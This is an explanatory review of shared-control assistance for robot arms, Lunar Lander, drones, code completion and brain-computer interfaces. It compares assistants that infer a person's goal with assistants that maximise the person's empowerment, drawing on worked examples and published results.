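# Keeping a person's options open or helping them finish: the trade-off in shared-control assistance

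## What shared control is, and how options and goals are measured

In shared control, also called shared autonomy, a person and an artificial agent both influence the same system or workspace. The agent acts on the person's behalf and is called an assistant, or a copilot when it operates the same controls as the person. Shared control makes sense when each party lacks something the other has. For example, a person flying a small drone struggles to manage many degrees of freedom at once, while software that flies the drone well lacks information about where the person wants it to land.

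A shared-control assistant can help by estimating which goal the person is pursuing and pushing towards it, or by leaving the choice of goal to the person and keeping many outcomes within their reach. A single action often serves both aims. They conflict when reaching one goal closes off the others, and then the designer's definitions of "goal" and "option" matter a good deal.

### Three systems

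Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, asked people to use a robot arm holding a fork to spear one of three bites of food on a plate. The fork's position and orientation are described by six quantities, but the joystick controls only two at a time, so participants pressed a button to switch among three control modes. The assistant received a camera image of the plate and the joystick signal, but was not given the person's choice of bite. It added its own motion to the person's.

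Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a copilot for Lunar Lander, a video game in which the pilot lands a small spacecraft on the moon. The copilot receives the pilot's key presses and controls the thrusters. At each step it estimates how well every available action would turn out, discards those that fall too far below the best, and executes the remaining action most similar to the pilot's. A tolerance setting between 0 and 1 determines how far is too far. At 1 the pilot's own action always goes through, and at 0 the copilot executes the action it estimates to be best. For human players, Reddy and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.6, dropping it to 0 whenever the player pressed no key.

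Code completion has the same structure, though it looks less like control. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) treat the program text as what both parties influence. A language model proposes a continuation, and the programmer accepts it, rejects it or declares the program finished. After accepting or rejecting it, the programmer types something of their own before the next proposal.

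With the arm and the lander, the person and the assistant control the same machine, so whatever the assistant does alters the effect of the person's command. When the two share only a workspace, each moves separately, and the assistant helps or harms the person through their shared surroundings. Javdani and colleagues also tested this arrangement, with a gift-wrapping task in which a person wrapped one box while the robot stamped another, and the two could collide or get in each other's way. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a simpler case, in which a person walks towards a goal on a grid and the assistant moves blocks that are too heavy for the person. The assistant can clear the person's path or put a block on the cell they are heading for. Code completion has features of both arrangements, since the programmer and the assistant write in the same file but take turns, and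 no suggestion enters the text without the programmer's consent.

### Rewards, endings and the rules of Lunar Lander

Researchers usually describe such situations as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making decisions step by step. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as the pose of the fork or the program text so far. An *action* moves the system to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A *policy* is a rule that assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to states. After each step, the designer's formula assigns a number, the *reward*, to what just happened, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.99, for example, a reward of 100 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts as about 37. (Javdani and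 colleagues minimise costs instead, which is equivalent to maximising rewards with the sign flipped.) A *terminal state*, such as the one reached when the programmer decides to finish or when there is a crash, ends the episode, with no further actions or rewards.

Lunar Lander has all of these pieces. Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the reference page for the standard game, lists a state of eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, rotation speed, and whether each of the two legs is touching the ground. The player has four actions (fire the main engine, fire the left thruster, fire the right thruster, or do nothing) and unlimited fuel, and the landing pad never moves. According to the game's source code, *lunar lander*, a safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, firing the engines subtracts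 a little, and an episode that scores at least 200 points counts as a solution.

Reddy and colleagues changed the game because a fixed landing pad leaves the assistant nothing to infer. In their version, the landing site's horizontal position is random in each round. Two flags mark it on the pilot's screen, but the copilot's state leaves it out, so even a copilot that flies perfectly needs the pilot to know where to go. Their version also has six actions, which combine three steering settings with the main engine on or off. A round lasts at most 20 seconds (1,000 steps at 50 frames a second) and ends sooner if the lander crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest on the ground.

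Part of the copilot's reward, a penalty for speed and tilt, suits any pilot. The rest depends on the hidden site: a large bonus for landing there and a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds. Du and colleagues use nearly the same game, but they also describe a negative reward for running out of time.

### Estimating the goal

The copilot lacks the goal, and the obvious evidence about it is what the person does. Goal inference turns that evidence into probabilities. The assistant starts with a list of candidate goals and a prior probability for each, and updates them with Bayes' rule as actions come in:

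P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) ÷ Σ P(actions | g) × P(g)

The sum runs over every candidate g on the list.

In a simpler experiment, Javdani and colleagues put a canteen, a block and a cup on a table in front of the arm. Suppose the assistant gives each object a prior of one third, and the person nudges the joystick left. Purely for illustration, suppose a person would make that move with probability 0.6 if they wanted the canteen, 0.3 if they wanted the block and 0.1 if they wanted the cup. The assistant multiplies each likelihood by its prior and divides by the sum of the products. Because the priors are equal, the updated probabilities are also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After a second nudge to the left, with the same likelihoods, they become about 0.78 for the canteen, 0.20 for the block and 0.02 for the cup.

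Those likelihoods have to come from a model of how people act. Javdani and colleagues assume that people are roughly efficient. The probability of an action falls exponentially with its expected cost on the way to the goal, so a move with an expected cost one unit higher is about 2.7 times less likely. They also assume that the goal stays fixed and that the person ignores the assistant. They feed only the joystick input into the rule, not the arm's movement. Otherwise the assistant's push towards the canteen would count as evidence for the canteen, and the assistant would grow more confident because of its own actions.

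Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the goals on the list. If the person wants a spoon that isn't on the list, the probabilities of the canteen, the block and the cup still add up to one, and one of them may well approach certainty. Designers can also do without a list. The most general form of the copilot that Reddy and colleagues built has no explicit goals. Its neural network takes the pilot's key presses as another input and has to learn from the rewards what they imply.

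### Measuring options

A measure of how open a person's options are should not depend on any particular goal. Option value is the benefit of being able to choose later, when a person knows more about what they want, and economists have a formal theory of it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open today.

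Du et al. and Ellis et al. both build on a quantity called empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in their 2005 paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as a guide to behaviour for agents without a specific task, and summed it up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They treat actions as messages and the world as a possibly noisy channel that carries them. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into future states.

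Entropy is the measure of uncertainty behind this definition. If an outcome S takes the value s with probability p(s), its entropy is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, k equally likely outcomes have log₂ k bits, and a certain outcome has none. Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty about the outcome that disappears once one knows the action:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

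It depends on how the person happens to behave. Someone who always presses the same key conveys nothing, however responsive the machine. Klyubin and colleagues therefore take the maximum over every way of choosing actions:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions from the current state and S is what the person perceives n steps later. The designer chooses the horizon n. The probabilities p(a) serve only to score the current state and do not predict what the person will do.

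Noise lowers the score even when it removes no outcome. Two buttons that send a lift up or down carry 1 bit if they always work as labelled, but only about half a bit if the lift goes the wrong way 11% of the time, even though both floors remain reachable. The score also depends on what one can perceive. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, gives the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The result is the same if one only looks at the page, but different if one also feels which hand moved.

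In a world without randomness, the person's actions determine the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the person can reach.

An assistant built on this idea scores the *person's* empowerment. Du and colleagues write the reward as

R = R_original + c × (human empowerment)

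where R_original covers general matters such as avoiding collisions and c, the empowerment weight, sets how much the person's options count. Exact capacities take too long to compute in a fast game, so for the lander they simulate ten random trajectories from the current state and use the variance of the final positions as a stand-in. Ellis and colleagues work from predictability. Where a language model finds the next stretch of code easy to predict, the programmer's typing carries little information, so they train the assistant to write that stretch and stop where the text becomes hard to predict. Both shortcuts stay some distance from the definition. There are also rival measures that start from goals, among them individual power, which adds up a person's chances of attaining each goal on a list.

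### A corridor with five cells

A person stands in a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and has two steps. At each step they move left, move right or stay, and a move into a wall leaves them where they are. From cell 3 they can end in any of the five cells, so their empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. From cell 5 they can end only in cells 3, 4 and 5, so it is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In the mazes of Klyubin and colleagues, two-step empowerment ranges from the same 1.58 bits in the worst cells to 3.70 bits in the best, from which an agent can reach 13 cells.

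The middle cell also shows why the definition takes a maximum. The person has nine two-step sequences, but several lead to the same place (left then right, right then left, and staying twice all end in cell 3). Someone who picked among the nine at random would end in the middle more often than in any other cell, and their actions would carry about 2.20 bits. Choosing sequences so that each final cell is equally likely raises this to the maximum, 2.32 bits.

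Suppose the person's goal is cell 5. As they walk there from the middle, each step lowers their empowerment, first to 2 bits at cell 4, where four cells are within two steps, and then to 1.58 bits at cell 5. An assistant that scored only arrival would help them reach cell 5, while one that scored only empowerment would do best by keeping them in the middle.

How large the loss is depends on the horizon:

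| Steps to take | Empowerment in cell 3 | In cell 4 | In cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 2 | 2.32 bits | 2.00 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 4 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

With four steps, every cell is reachable from every other, so the conflict disappears. It also disappears if the goal is cell 3, because walking there from either end raises empowerment.

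The number of bits also depends on what counts as an outcome. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) count distinguishable paths instead of end points and let the person react to what happens along the way. With two steps, that gives nine paths from the middle cell (3.17 bits) and five from the end cell (2.32 bits). Both values are higher than when counting end points, but the end cell's is still the lower of the two.

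A longer horizon does not help if cell 5 is a terminal state, such as a room whose door locks behind the person. Only one future then remains, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0, and the person loses all of it on arrival, whatever the horizon. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death, but the formula gives the same value when the agent has finished what it set out to do. Landing is a terminal state of this kind, because a lander at rest between the flags has no moves left, while one in steady flight above them can still go almost anywhere. This partly explains why the copilot of Du and colleagues hovered and kept the pilot from landing when they set the empowerment weight too high.

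## The case for working out the goal and helping to reach it

Someone using a joystick usually has a goal, and how they move the joystick is evidence of what it is. Identifying the goal is the hard part, but people's movements towards a known goal are fairly stereotyped, so software can help with them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández gives the example of looking for a glass of water. A machine that has identified the goal can finish the job faster than a person working through a clumsy interface.

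Acting on the guess can save time on average even when the guess is uncertain. Suppose that helping towards the guessed goal saves the person 10 seconds if the guess is right and delays them by 5 seconds if it is wrong, because they have to steer back. If the guess is right with probability p, the expected saving is 10p − 5(1 − p) seconds, which is positive whenever p is above one third. If a wrong guess would delay the person by 190 seconds, for example because the arm knocks the glass over, the assistant should wait until p is above 95%.

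On this view, an assistant does not need a separate reward for keeping options open. An option matters to the extent that the person may turn out to want it, and the probabilities and costs already account for that. Much of the disagreement with the other camp is about whether assistants ever have reliable enough probabilities and costs.

### Policy blending

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, had people steer a robot arm by moving their own arms. A camera system tracked the person's skeleton and turned the pose of their arm into a pose for the robot. The assistant then predicted the person's goal and mixed its own command with theirs.

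The prediction applies the exponential rule for single joystick moves to whole paths, so costlier paths are less likely. For each candidate goal G, the assistant adds up the cost of the path so far and the cheapest way to finish from here, and subtracts the cheapest path from the start:

score(G) = P(G) × exp(−[C(start → now) + C\*(now → G) − C\*(start → G)])

C is the cost that the person has actually run up, C\* is the lowest possible cost, and P(G) is the prior probability. The bracket measures the detour that the person would have made if G were their goal. A large detour makes G unlikely, and the assistant picks the goal with the highest score. (The formula is a simplification that suits quadratic costs. The general version also has a term for how sharply cost rises around the best path.)

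In this invented example, the cost is distance, at one unit per 10 cm. A cup stands 30 cm to the right of the hand and a bottle stands 100 cm straight ahead. The person moves 40 cm ahead. The hand is now 50 cm from the cup and 60 cm from the bottle, so a rule that picks the nearest object would choose the cup. But this path would be a detour of 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 cm for someone who wanted the cup, and no detour for someone who wanted the bottle. The scores are e⁻⁶ (about 0.0025) and 1, which with equal priors gives the bottle a probability of about 99.8%. Dragan and Srinivasa call rules that ignore the path "amnesic". In their study, eight people grasped objects from a table that held two, and the assigned goal was always the farther one, which is the kind of case the nearest-object rule gets wrong.

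For the second step, the assistant works out the pose P that it would move to next on the way to the predicted goal, and combines it with the pose U that the person asked for:

next pose = (1 − α) × U + α × P

At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the robot does. If the prediction is right, α = 0.5 halves the person's error at each step, so they can be twice as far off and still end up in the same place. Many older devices are special cases of this blending. A force field that pushes a remote-controlled vehicle away from obstacles is a blend with a constant α, and a robot that takes over the grasp once it is close enough switches α from 0 to 1.

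Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should depend on how confident the assistant is in its prediction. A simple measure of confidence is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. If D is 60 cm, confidence is 0.5 at 30 cm and 0.9 at 6 cm. The probability of the predicted goal can also be used as the measure. Designers still have to decide how much help a given confidence warrants. "Timid" assistance adds little even when the assistant is confident, and "aggressive" assistance takes over even when the assistant is unsure. In the 2012 study, aggressive assistance did better on hard tasks, and opinions were split on easy ones. The journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concluded that α should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user, and even on who the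 user is.

The person's and robot's commands could cancel, leaving the arm stuck. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the person can always get it moving again, apart from some perverse cases. In the main one, the robot pushes directly against every possible input, k times as hard as the person, and α is exactly 1/(k + 1). The guarantee is weak because it only covers standing still. If α is 1 and the predicted goal is wrong, the arm keeps moving and the theorem holds, but the person can't control where it goes.

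Blending also tends to provide help late. When two objects are side by side, each one's probability of being the goal stays near one half until the hand has almost arrived. An assistant that waits for confidence in a single goal therefore does little for most of the movement, although it could have moved the arm towards both.

### Hindsight optimisation

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, remove the need for the assistant to settle on one goal. They add the person's goal to the state of a Markov decision process. Because the assistant can't observe the goal, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. The assistant's belief, b(g), is the probability it currently assigns to each candidate goal g.

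Ideally the assistant would choose its action by considering every input that might follow, how each would change its belief, what it would then do, and so on to the end of the task. That tree grows far too quickly for anything as complex as a robot arm. Hindsight optimisation is an approximation that avoids it. For each goal separately, the assistant computes Q_g(s, a), the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible towards g. These are ordinary planning problems, since each treats the goal as known. The assistant then averages the costs over its belief and takes the action with the lowest average:

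Q(b, s, a) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(s, a)

Suppose the arm can go left towards a canteen, right towards a block, or forward between them, with these made-up costs in seconds:

| Action | If the goal is the canteen | If the goal is the block | Average at 50% canteen | Average at 90% canteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 15 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Right | 15 | 9 | 12 | 14.4 |
| Forward | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When both objects are equally likely to be the goal, the assistant moves forward, which helps whichever one the person wants. It turns left once the canteen's probability passes five sixths, or about 83%. This threshold follows from the costs, so no designer had to choose it. For a while the assistant also keeps both objects within easy reach, although it isn't rewarded for keeping options open. Nothing ensures that an object missing from the list stays within reach.

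Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with assistance that first predicts a goal and then acts on it. People using hindsight optimisation reached their goals faster and gave less input, though they did not clearly prefer it.

The weak point is the definition of Q_g as the cost of acting well towards g after the current step. An assistant can only act that way if it knows that g is the goal, so averaging these costs assumes that the assistant is uncertain for one more step and then learns the goal without having to do anything to find out. The resulting cost estimates are too low, since an assistant that knows the goal can never do worse than one that doesn't.

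It also follows that the assistant never acts in order to learn. Suppose that moving forward brings the arm to a spot where the person's input looks the same for either object. The assistant has to guess there, and a wrong guess costs 10 seconds, so at even odds the true expected cost of moving forward is 15 seconds. Pausing at the start to see which way the person pushes would settle the matter, at a total of 11 seconds for either object. A planner that took its own future doubt into account would pause. Hindsight optimisation compares 11 with 10 and moves forward, because its calculation already counts on the doubt going away. (Assistance games, a framework in which the assistant plans around its uncertainty about what the person wants, can give such a pause its proper value.)

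This probably matters little while the person keeps steering, because joystick input arrives continuously and doubt about the goal does usually fade. It matters more when the person stops steering and lets the machine work, which good assistance tends to encourage.

### A copilot that overrides only bad actions

Both methods need a list of goals, a model of how the machine moves and a model of how the person behaves. Reddy and colleagues designed a copilot to work without all three. It learns by trial and error how much future reward to expect from each action. The pilot has to provide only key presses and a verdict at the end of each round, which could be as simple as pressing a button to report success.

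The copilot could just execute the action with the highest estimate. Reddy and colleagues advise against this because people steer by watching what their commands do. A pilot whose commands keep having no effect gets worse at giving them, and the copilot then has worse evidence to go on. The tolerance setting therefore leaves the pilot some room. In full, an action is acceptable if

Q(action) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − tolerance) × [Q(best) − Q(worst)]

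and closeness to the pilot's action means agreement on steering and main engine. Say the best action has an estimate of 10, the worst −10 and the pilot's own 0. The pilot's action is 10 above the worst. At a tolerance of 0.6 the bar is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the action goes through. At 0.4 the bar is 12, and the copilot replaces it.

The margin is relative to the gap between the best action and the worst. Unless the tolerance is 1, the copilot therefore always overrides a pilot who picks the worst action, even when all six actions are nearly equally good and the choice hardly matters.

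Reddy and colleagues first tried the copilot with simulated pilots. The "laggy" pilot flies well but repeats its previous action 85% of the time. The "noisy" pilot flies well but takes a random action 30% of the time. The "sensor" pilot only fires the side thruster that indicates the direction of the landing site, and ignores gravity.

| Pilot | Success alone | Crashes alone | Success with copilot | Crashes with copilot |
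|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (copilot flies alone) | – | – | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Sensor | 0% | 100% | 6.0% | 65.0% |
| Laggy | 15% | 75% | 28.7% | 18.6% |
| Noisy | 15% | 70% | 24.0% | 16.0% |

The copilot on its own almost never lands at the landing site because it can't see where the site is. When it is paired with a laggy or noisy pilot, the team lands there far more often than either does alone. These teams still succeed much less often than a simulated pilot that flies near-optimally and can see the site, which succeeds 72% of the time.

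The crash columns show that the copilot mostly turned crashes into harmless failures. For the laggy pilot, crashes fell by 56 percentage points, while successes rose by only 14. Over half of the assisted rounds ended in neither a crash nor a success, for example because time ran out or the lander settled in the wrong place.

The copilot also had to learn what a particular pilot's key presses meant. In a separate comparison, the sensor pilot succeeded 46% of the time with a copilot trained with it, but only 0% to 10% of the time with copilots trained with the other pilots or alone. The laggy pilot did about as well with a copilot trained alone (29%) as with one trained with it (31%), presumably because its actions are good but late. When Reddy and colleagues supplied the possible landing sites and a roughly correct model of the laggy pilot, Bayesian goal inference worked better than having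 the network learn to interpret the key presses. They recommend goal inference when such a model is available.

Twelve people then played the game. After 20 practice rounds, each flew 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot, in a version with sturdier landing legs because the standard game was too hard for them. Every participant landed at the site significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot than without it. Each participant also succeeded more often with the copilot than the copilot did flying alone, but crashed more often too. The person knows where to land but also makes mistakes, so a designer who cared only about avoiding crashes would let the copilot fly alone.

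Participants said that the copilot helped them avoid crashing, but they also found it inconsistent and said it stabilised the craft too much, which slowed the descent. This is similar to the complaint about hovering, but this copilot's reward doesn't measure the pilot's options. The penalties for speed, tilt and crashing may be enough to make an assistant slow to descend.

In the drone study, four people had to land a real quadrotor on a pad with its camera facing one of four things in the room, such as a red chair or a door. The copilot received the pad's position but not the choice of object. As in the game, the team succeeded more often and crashed less often than the pilot alone. It also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but crashed more. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because of the small sample. The study is also a poor test of the override rule,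 because they set the tolerance to 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and to 0 otherwise. The copilot therefore never corrected a command and flew only when the pilot let go. Pilots soon divided the work by turning the drone to face the object first, then letting the copilot fly it to the pad.

### Where the guess goes wrong

An assistant can have a high average success rate and still fail badly in some situations. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, use a computer search to find such situations. A scenario in shared control is an arrangement of objects and a sequence of human inputs, and there are far too many to try them all. Random sampling mostly produces uneventful scenarios, and an ordinary optimiser tends to return variations on a single bad case. Quality diversity algorithms sort scenarios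 into many categories, keep the most extreme example found so far in each, and alter those examples to produce new candidates. When used to search for failures, they give a designer the worst failure found in each category.

Some of the problems follow directly from the formulas. If the bottle is directly behind the cup and the person reaches for the bottle without error, neither object implies a detour until the hand gets to the cup, so their scores are tied. But if confidence depends on distance, it rises as the hand approaches the cup and reaches 90% at 6 cm, even though the two objects are equally likely targets. If a slight wobble or a slightly higher prior favours the cup, the blend pulls the hand into it. A probability-based measure would have stayed at one half, so this failure comes from the confidence measure, and better steering by the person would not prevent it.

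Averaging two commands can also be dangerous even when each is safe. If the person steers the arm 10 cm left around a vase and the robot's plan goes 10 cm right, weighting them equally (α = 0.5) sends the arm straight into the vase. Reddy and colleagues' copilot avoids this problem because it executes one whole action rather than an average of two.

A goal that isn't on the list, like the spoon on the table, is a harder problem because the person has to work against the assistant's push towards a listed goal. Inference can then hinder the person, as in Du and colleagues' block-moving gridworld, where help based on inferred goals could block the true one. A designer can have the assistant hand back control when no listed goal explains the input well, but then the person loses assistance exactly when they are doing something new.

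### Copilots for brain signals

Goal-directed help should be most useful when a person's own commands are poorest, and recent work on brain-computer interfaces is a good test of this. These devices turn brain activity into commands for a cursor or a robot arm. Surgically implanted devices pick up clearer signals but carry the risks and costs of neurosurgery. A cap that records electrical activity from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) is safer, but its signals are much noisier.

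In 2025, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, added a copilot to such a cap. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, describes the decoder as a neural network that extracts features from the EEG signal and passes them to a Kalman filter. This standard method tracks a moving quantity through noise by weighing each new measurement against what the previous estimates predict. The system keeps adjusting the decoder while the person uses it. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) explains that a separate camera-based system observes the decoded movements and the scene, infers what the person is trying to do, and helps guide the cursor or position the blocks.

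Four people took part, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. In the first task, they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. With the copilot, their hit rate rose 2.1-fold for the participants without impairments and 3.9-fold for the paralysed participant. In the second task, they used a robot arm to move four blocks to set positions. The paralysed participant could complete this task only with the copilot, taking about six and a half minutes, and the review gives his success rate as 93%.

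These effects are large, and the participant with paralysis gained the most on the cursor task, as the goal-directed view would predict. But the results come from very few people. Fernández, writing for Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the study had a single patient and no control group, and that its tasks did not simulate daily life. The jump from failure to 93% also doesn't show how much of the work the participant was doing. Answering that question in Lunar Lander required a comparison with the copilot flying alone.

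Some more recent work lets people state the goal outright. An editorial from early 2026, *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, describes a system by Douglas and colleagues in which several users coordinate several robots, with involvement ranging from direct neural control to specifying a high-level goal. According to the editorial, more autonomy reduced the users' workload without loss of accuracy or efficiency. Naming the goal removes most of the guesswork, but Dragan and Srinivasa noted in 2012, when the alternative was clicking on an object in a screen menu, that inferring the goal from movement is often faster and more natural, and lets a person change their mind halfway by moving differently.

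Picking a person's goal from a list also works only if that goal is on the list. The UCLA tasks were close to ideal in this respect, because their eight targets and four blocks made a short, complete list. The review lists environments with unknown targets as a direction for future research.

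## The case for widening a person's options and leaving the goal to them

An assistant that never guesses a person's goal can't act on a wrong guess. It can still clear a path, open a door or steady a machine, because such help is useful for most of the goals the person might have. If the person changes their mind, the assistant has no earlier guess to correct. It can also help people whose goals are vague or contradictory, when there is no definite goal to infer.

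Who does the work also matters. Du and colleagues imagine someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could move the objects so that they can walk. Either way the person gets there, but only someone who is walking can stop halfway, turn round or go into a side room. Du and colleagues think that whether clearing the way is better depends on the context, and that the boundary between helping a person with a task and doing it for them isn't clearly defined.

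### A replacement for Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story, require a robot to keep people from harm, to obey them unless that would cause harm, and to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two duties. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, agree with the spirit of the laws but doubt that a robot could follow them. Even lawyers argue about what counts as harm, and a robot has less basis for judging it because it perceives the world so differently from a person. A shutdown switch isn't a general solution either, because a sudden stop can hurt someone who depends on what the robot is doing.

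Their proposal replaces the wording of the laws with three channel capacities. Robot empowerment runs from the robot's actions to its own sensors and replaces self-protection, since a broken robot has no empowerment. Human empowerment runs from the person's actions to what the person perceives and replaces the duty to prevent harm. Transfer empowerment replaces obedience. It runs from the person's actions to the robot's sensors and is high when the robot responds to what the person does.

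Later work on assistance took up the part about human empowerment. The robot chooses its actions to raise the person's empowerment score. An injury reduces what a person can do, so the robot will act to prevent one even though nobody has defined "injury" for it. The score also falls if the robot stands in the person's way or behaves erratically, since erratic behaviour makes the results of the person's actions less predictable.

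In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam bars the person's way. The beam can't damage the robot, and the robot's body can block it. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right next to the person and obstructs them. The robot has an incentive to block the beam only when the person is close enough to cross, and it needs no information about whether they want to cross.

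Transfer empowerment can also help a person command a robot by gesture. It doesn't matter which response the robot gives to a gesture, as long as it is consistent, because the person can learn the pattern and use it as a command. Salge and Polani also point out that control over a single variable is limited, so if one party has complete control of it, the other has none. A robot in the same room can often add to what a person can do without taking anything away, but with shared controls, a copilot that takes full control of the lander's position, even if it flies smoothly, leaves the pilot with no control over it.

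The proposal has limits, which the paper discusses. The robot must recognise people, have a model of what they can do and perceive, and use a time horizon. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead might stop a bullet, but it would oppose any restriction whose benefits appear only years later. Its designer must also decide which of the person's senses to model. If the model tracks only position, the robot protects the person's ability to move about and ignores everything else they might care about. This is a milder form of the incomplete goal list problem, because the designer no longer has to list goals but still has to choose which differences between outcomes count.

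The evidence in the 2017 paper is a set of simple simulations, which Salge and Polani present as proofs of principle. They also cite a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment.

### Assistance via Empowerment

Du and colleagues turned the idea into a method for training assistants, called Assistance via Empowerment (AvE). In their reward formula, the weight c is the number of points the assistant gets per step for each bit of the person's empowerment. With c = 2, for example, opening a door that doubles the number of places the person can reach adds one bit, which earns the assistant 2 points at every step while the door stays open. With c = 0, the assistant gets no points for the person's empowerment.

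In their example with four doors, a person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers the goal mistakenly picks door B and opens it. A robot that scores empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves door A shut because the person wouldn't fit through it, and door D because it leads to the same place as C. This second robot doesn't need to know the person's intentions, but it does need to know how big the person is and where every door goes.

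On a grid, the assistant can estimate empowerment by simulating many random trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. In Lunar Lander, almost every trajectory ends in a slightly different state, so the assistant uses the variance of the end states instead of counting them. Using variance assumes that noise is about equally strong in every state and weak compared with the effect of actions.

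Both assumptions matter because variance can't separate the spread that actions cause from the spread that chance causes. Suppose that in calm air the pilot's actions contribute a variance of 4 to the end position and chance contributes 1. In gusty air the actions contribute 2 and chance contributes 8. The total is 5 in calm air and 10 in gusty air, so the assistant would steer towards the gusts. For noise of the usual bell-shaped kind, the information that gets through is

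½ × log₂(1 + variance from actions ÷ variance from chance)

which is 1.16 bits in calm air and 0.16 bits in gusty air. The stand-in prefers the place where the pilot has far less control.

Variance can also be a poor stand-in for empowerment when there is no noise, because it measures how far apart the end points are, not how many there are. Someone who can only end up 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right has 1 bit of empowerment, and a variance of 100 if both are equally likely. Someone who can also stop at any whole metre in between has 21 end points and 4.39 bits, but a variance of only about 37 if all are equally likely. Du and colleagues compared the stand-in with known empowerment values for a swinging pendulum and found that both peak when the pendulum is upright. They left a rigorous study of the stand-in's properties to later work.

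### People trapped by blocks

Du and colleagues compare empowerment with goal inference directly in a gridworld with heavy blocks. The "person" is a program that heads greedily for a goal cell. The assistant doesn't see the goal, but it can move a block into any free neighbouring cell. In one set-up, two blocks trap the person in a corner. In the other, the person stands in the centre with a block on each of the four sides. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

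The goal-inferring assistant received either a large candidate set containing every possible cell or a small set of two cells, which in some trials left out the true goal. An oracle that knows the goal shows the best any assistant could do. The mean steps in the table exclude failed trials.

| Assistant | Success, corner | Mean steps, corner | Success, centre | Mean steps, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
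| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, goal included | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Variance stand-in | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Oracle | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

When the list of possible goals was short and correct, goal inference never failed and was faster than empowerment. Du and colleagues recommend it for such cases. When the list was long or wrong, goal inference failed in up to half of the trials, while empowerment never failed with any list.

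The failures come from a deadlock. The assistant is mistaken or unsure about the goal and moves a block on top of it. The person walks up to the block, can't move it, and waits. Waiting gives the assistant no new evidence, so its probabilities don't change and it leaves the block there until the trial runs out of time. An assistant that valued the person's options would move the block, since the person has more places to go without it. Du and colleagues suggest that a hybrid could infer goals normally and switch to empowerment when this happens.

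Better inference might also prevent some of these deadlocks. A person who waits beside a block probably wants the cell underneath, and that cell is on the assistant's list when every cell is a candidate. An assistant with a model of waiting could infer this, so the 50% success rate partly reflects a crude model of people. Modeling waiting would help little when the true goal is missing from the list, because no goal on the list would explain the waiting.

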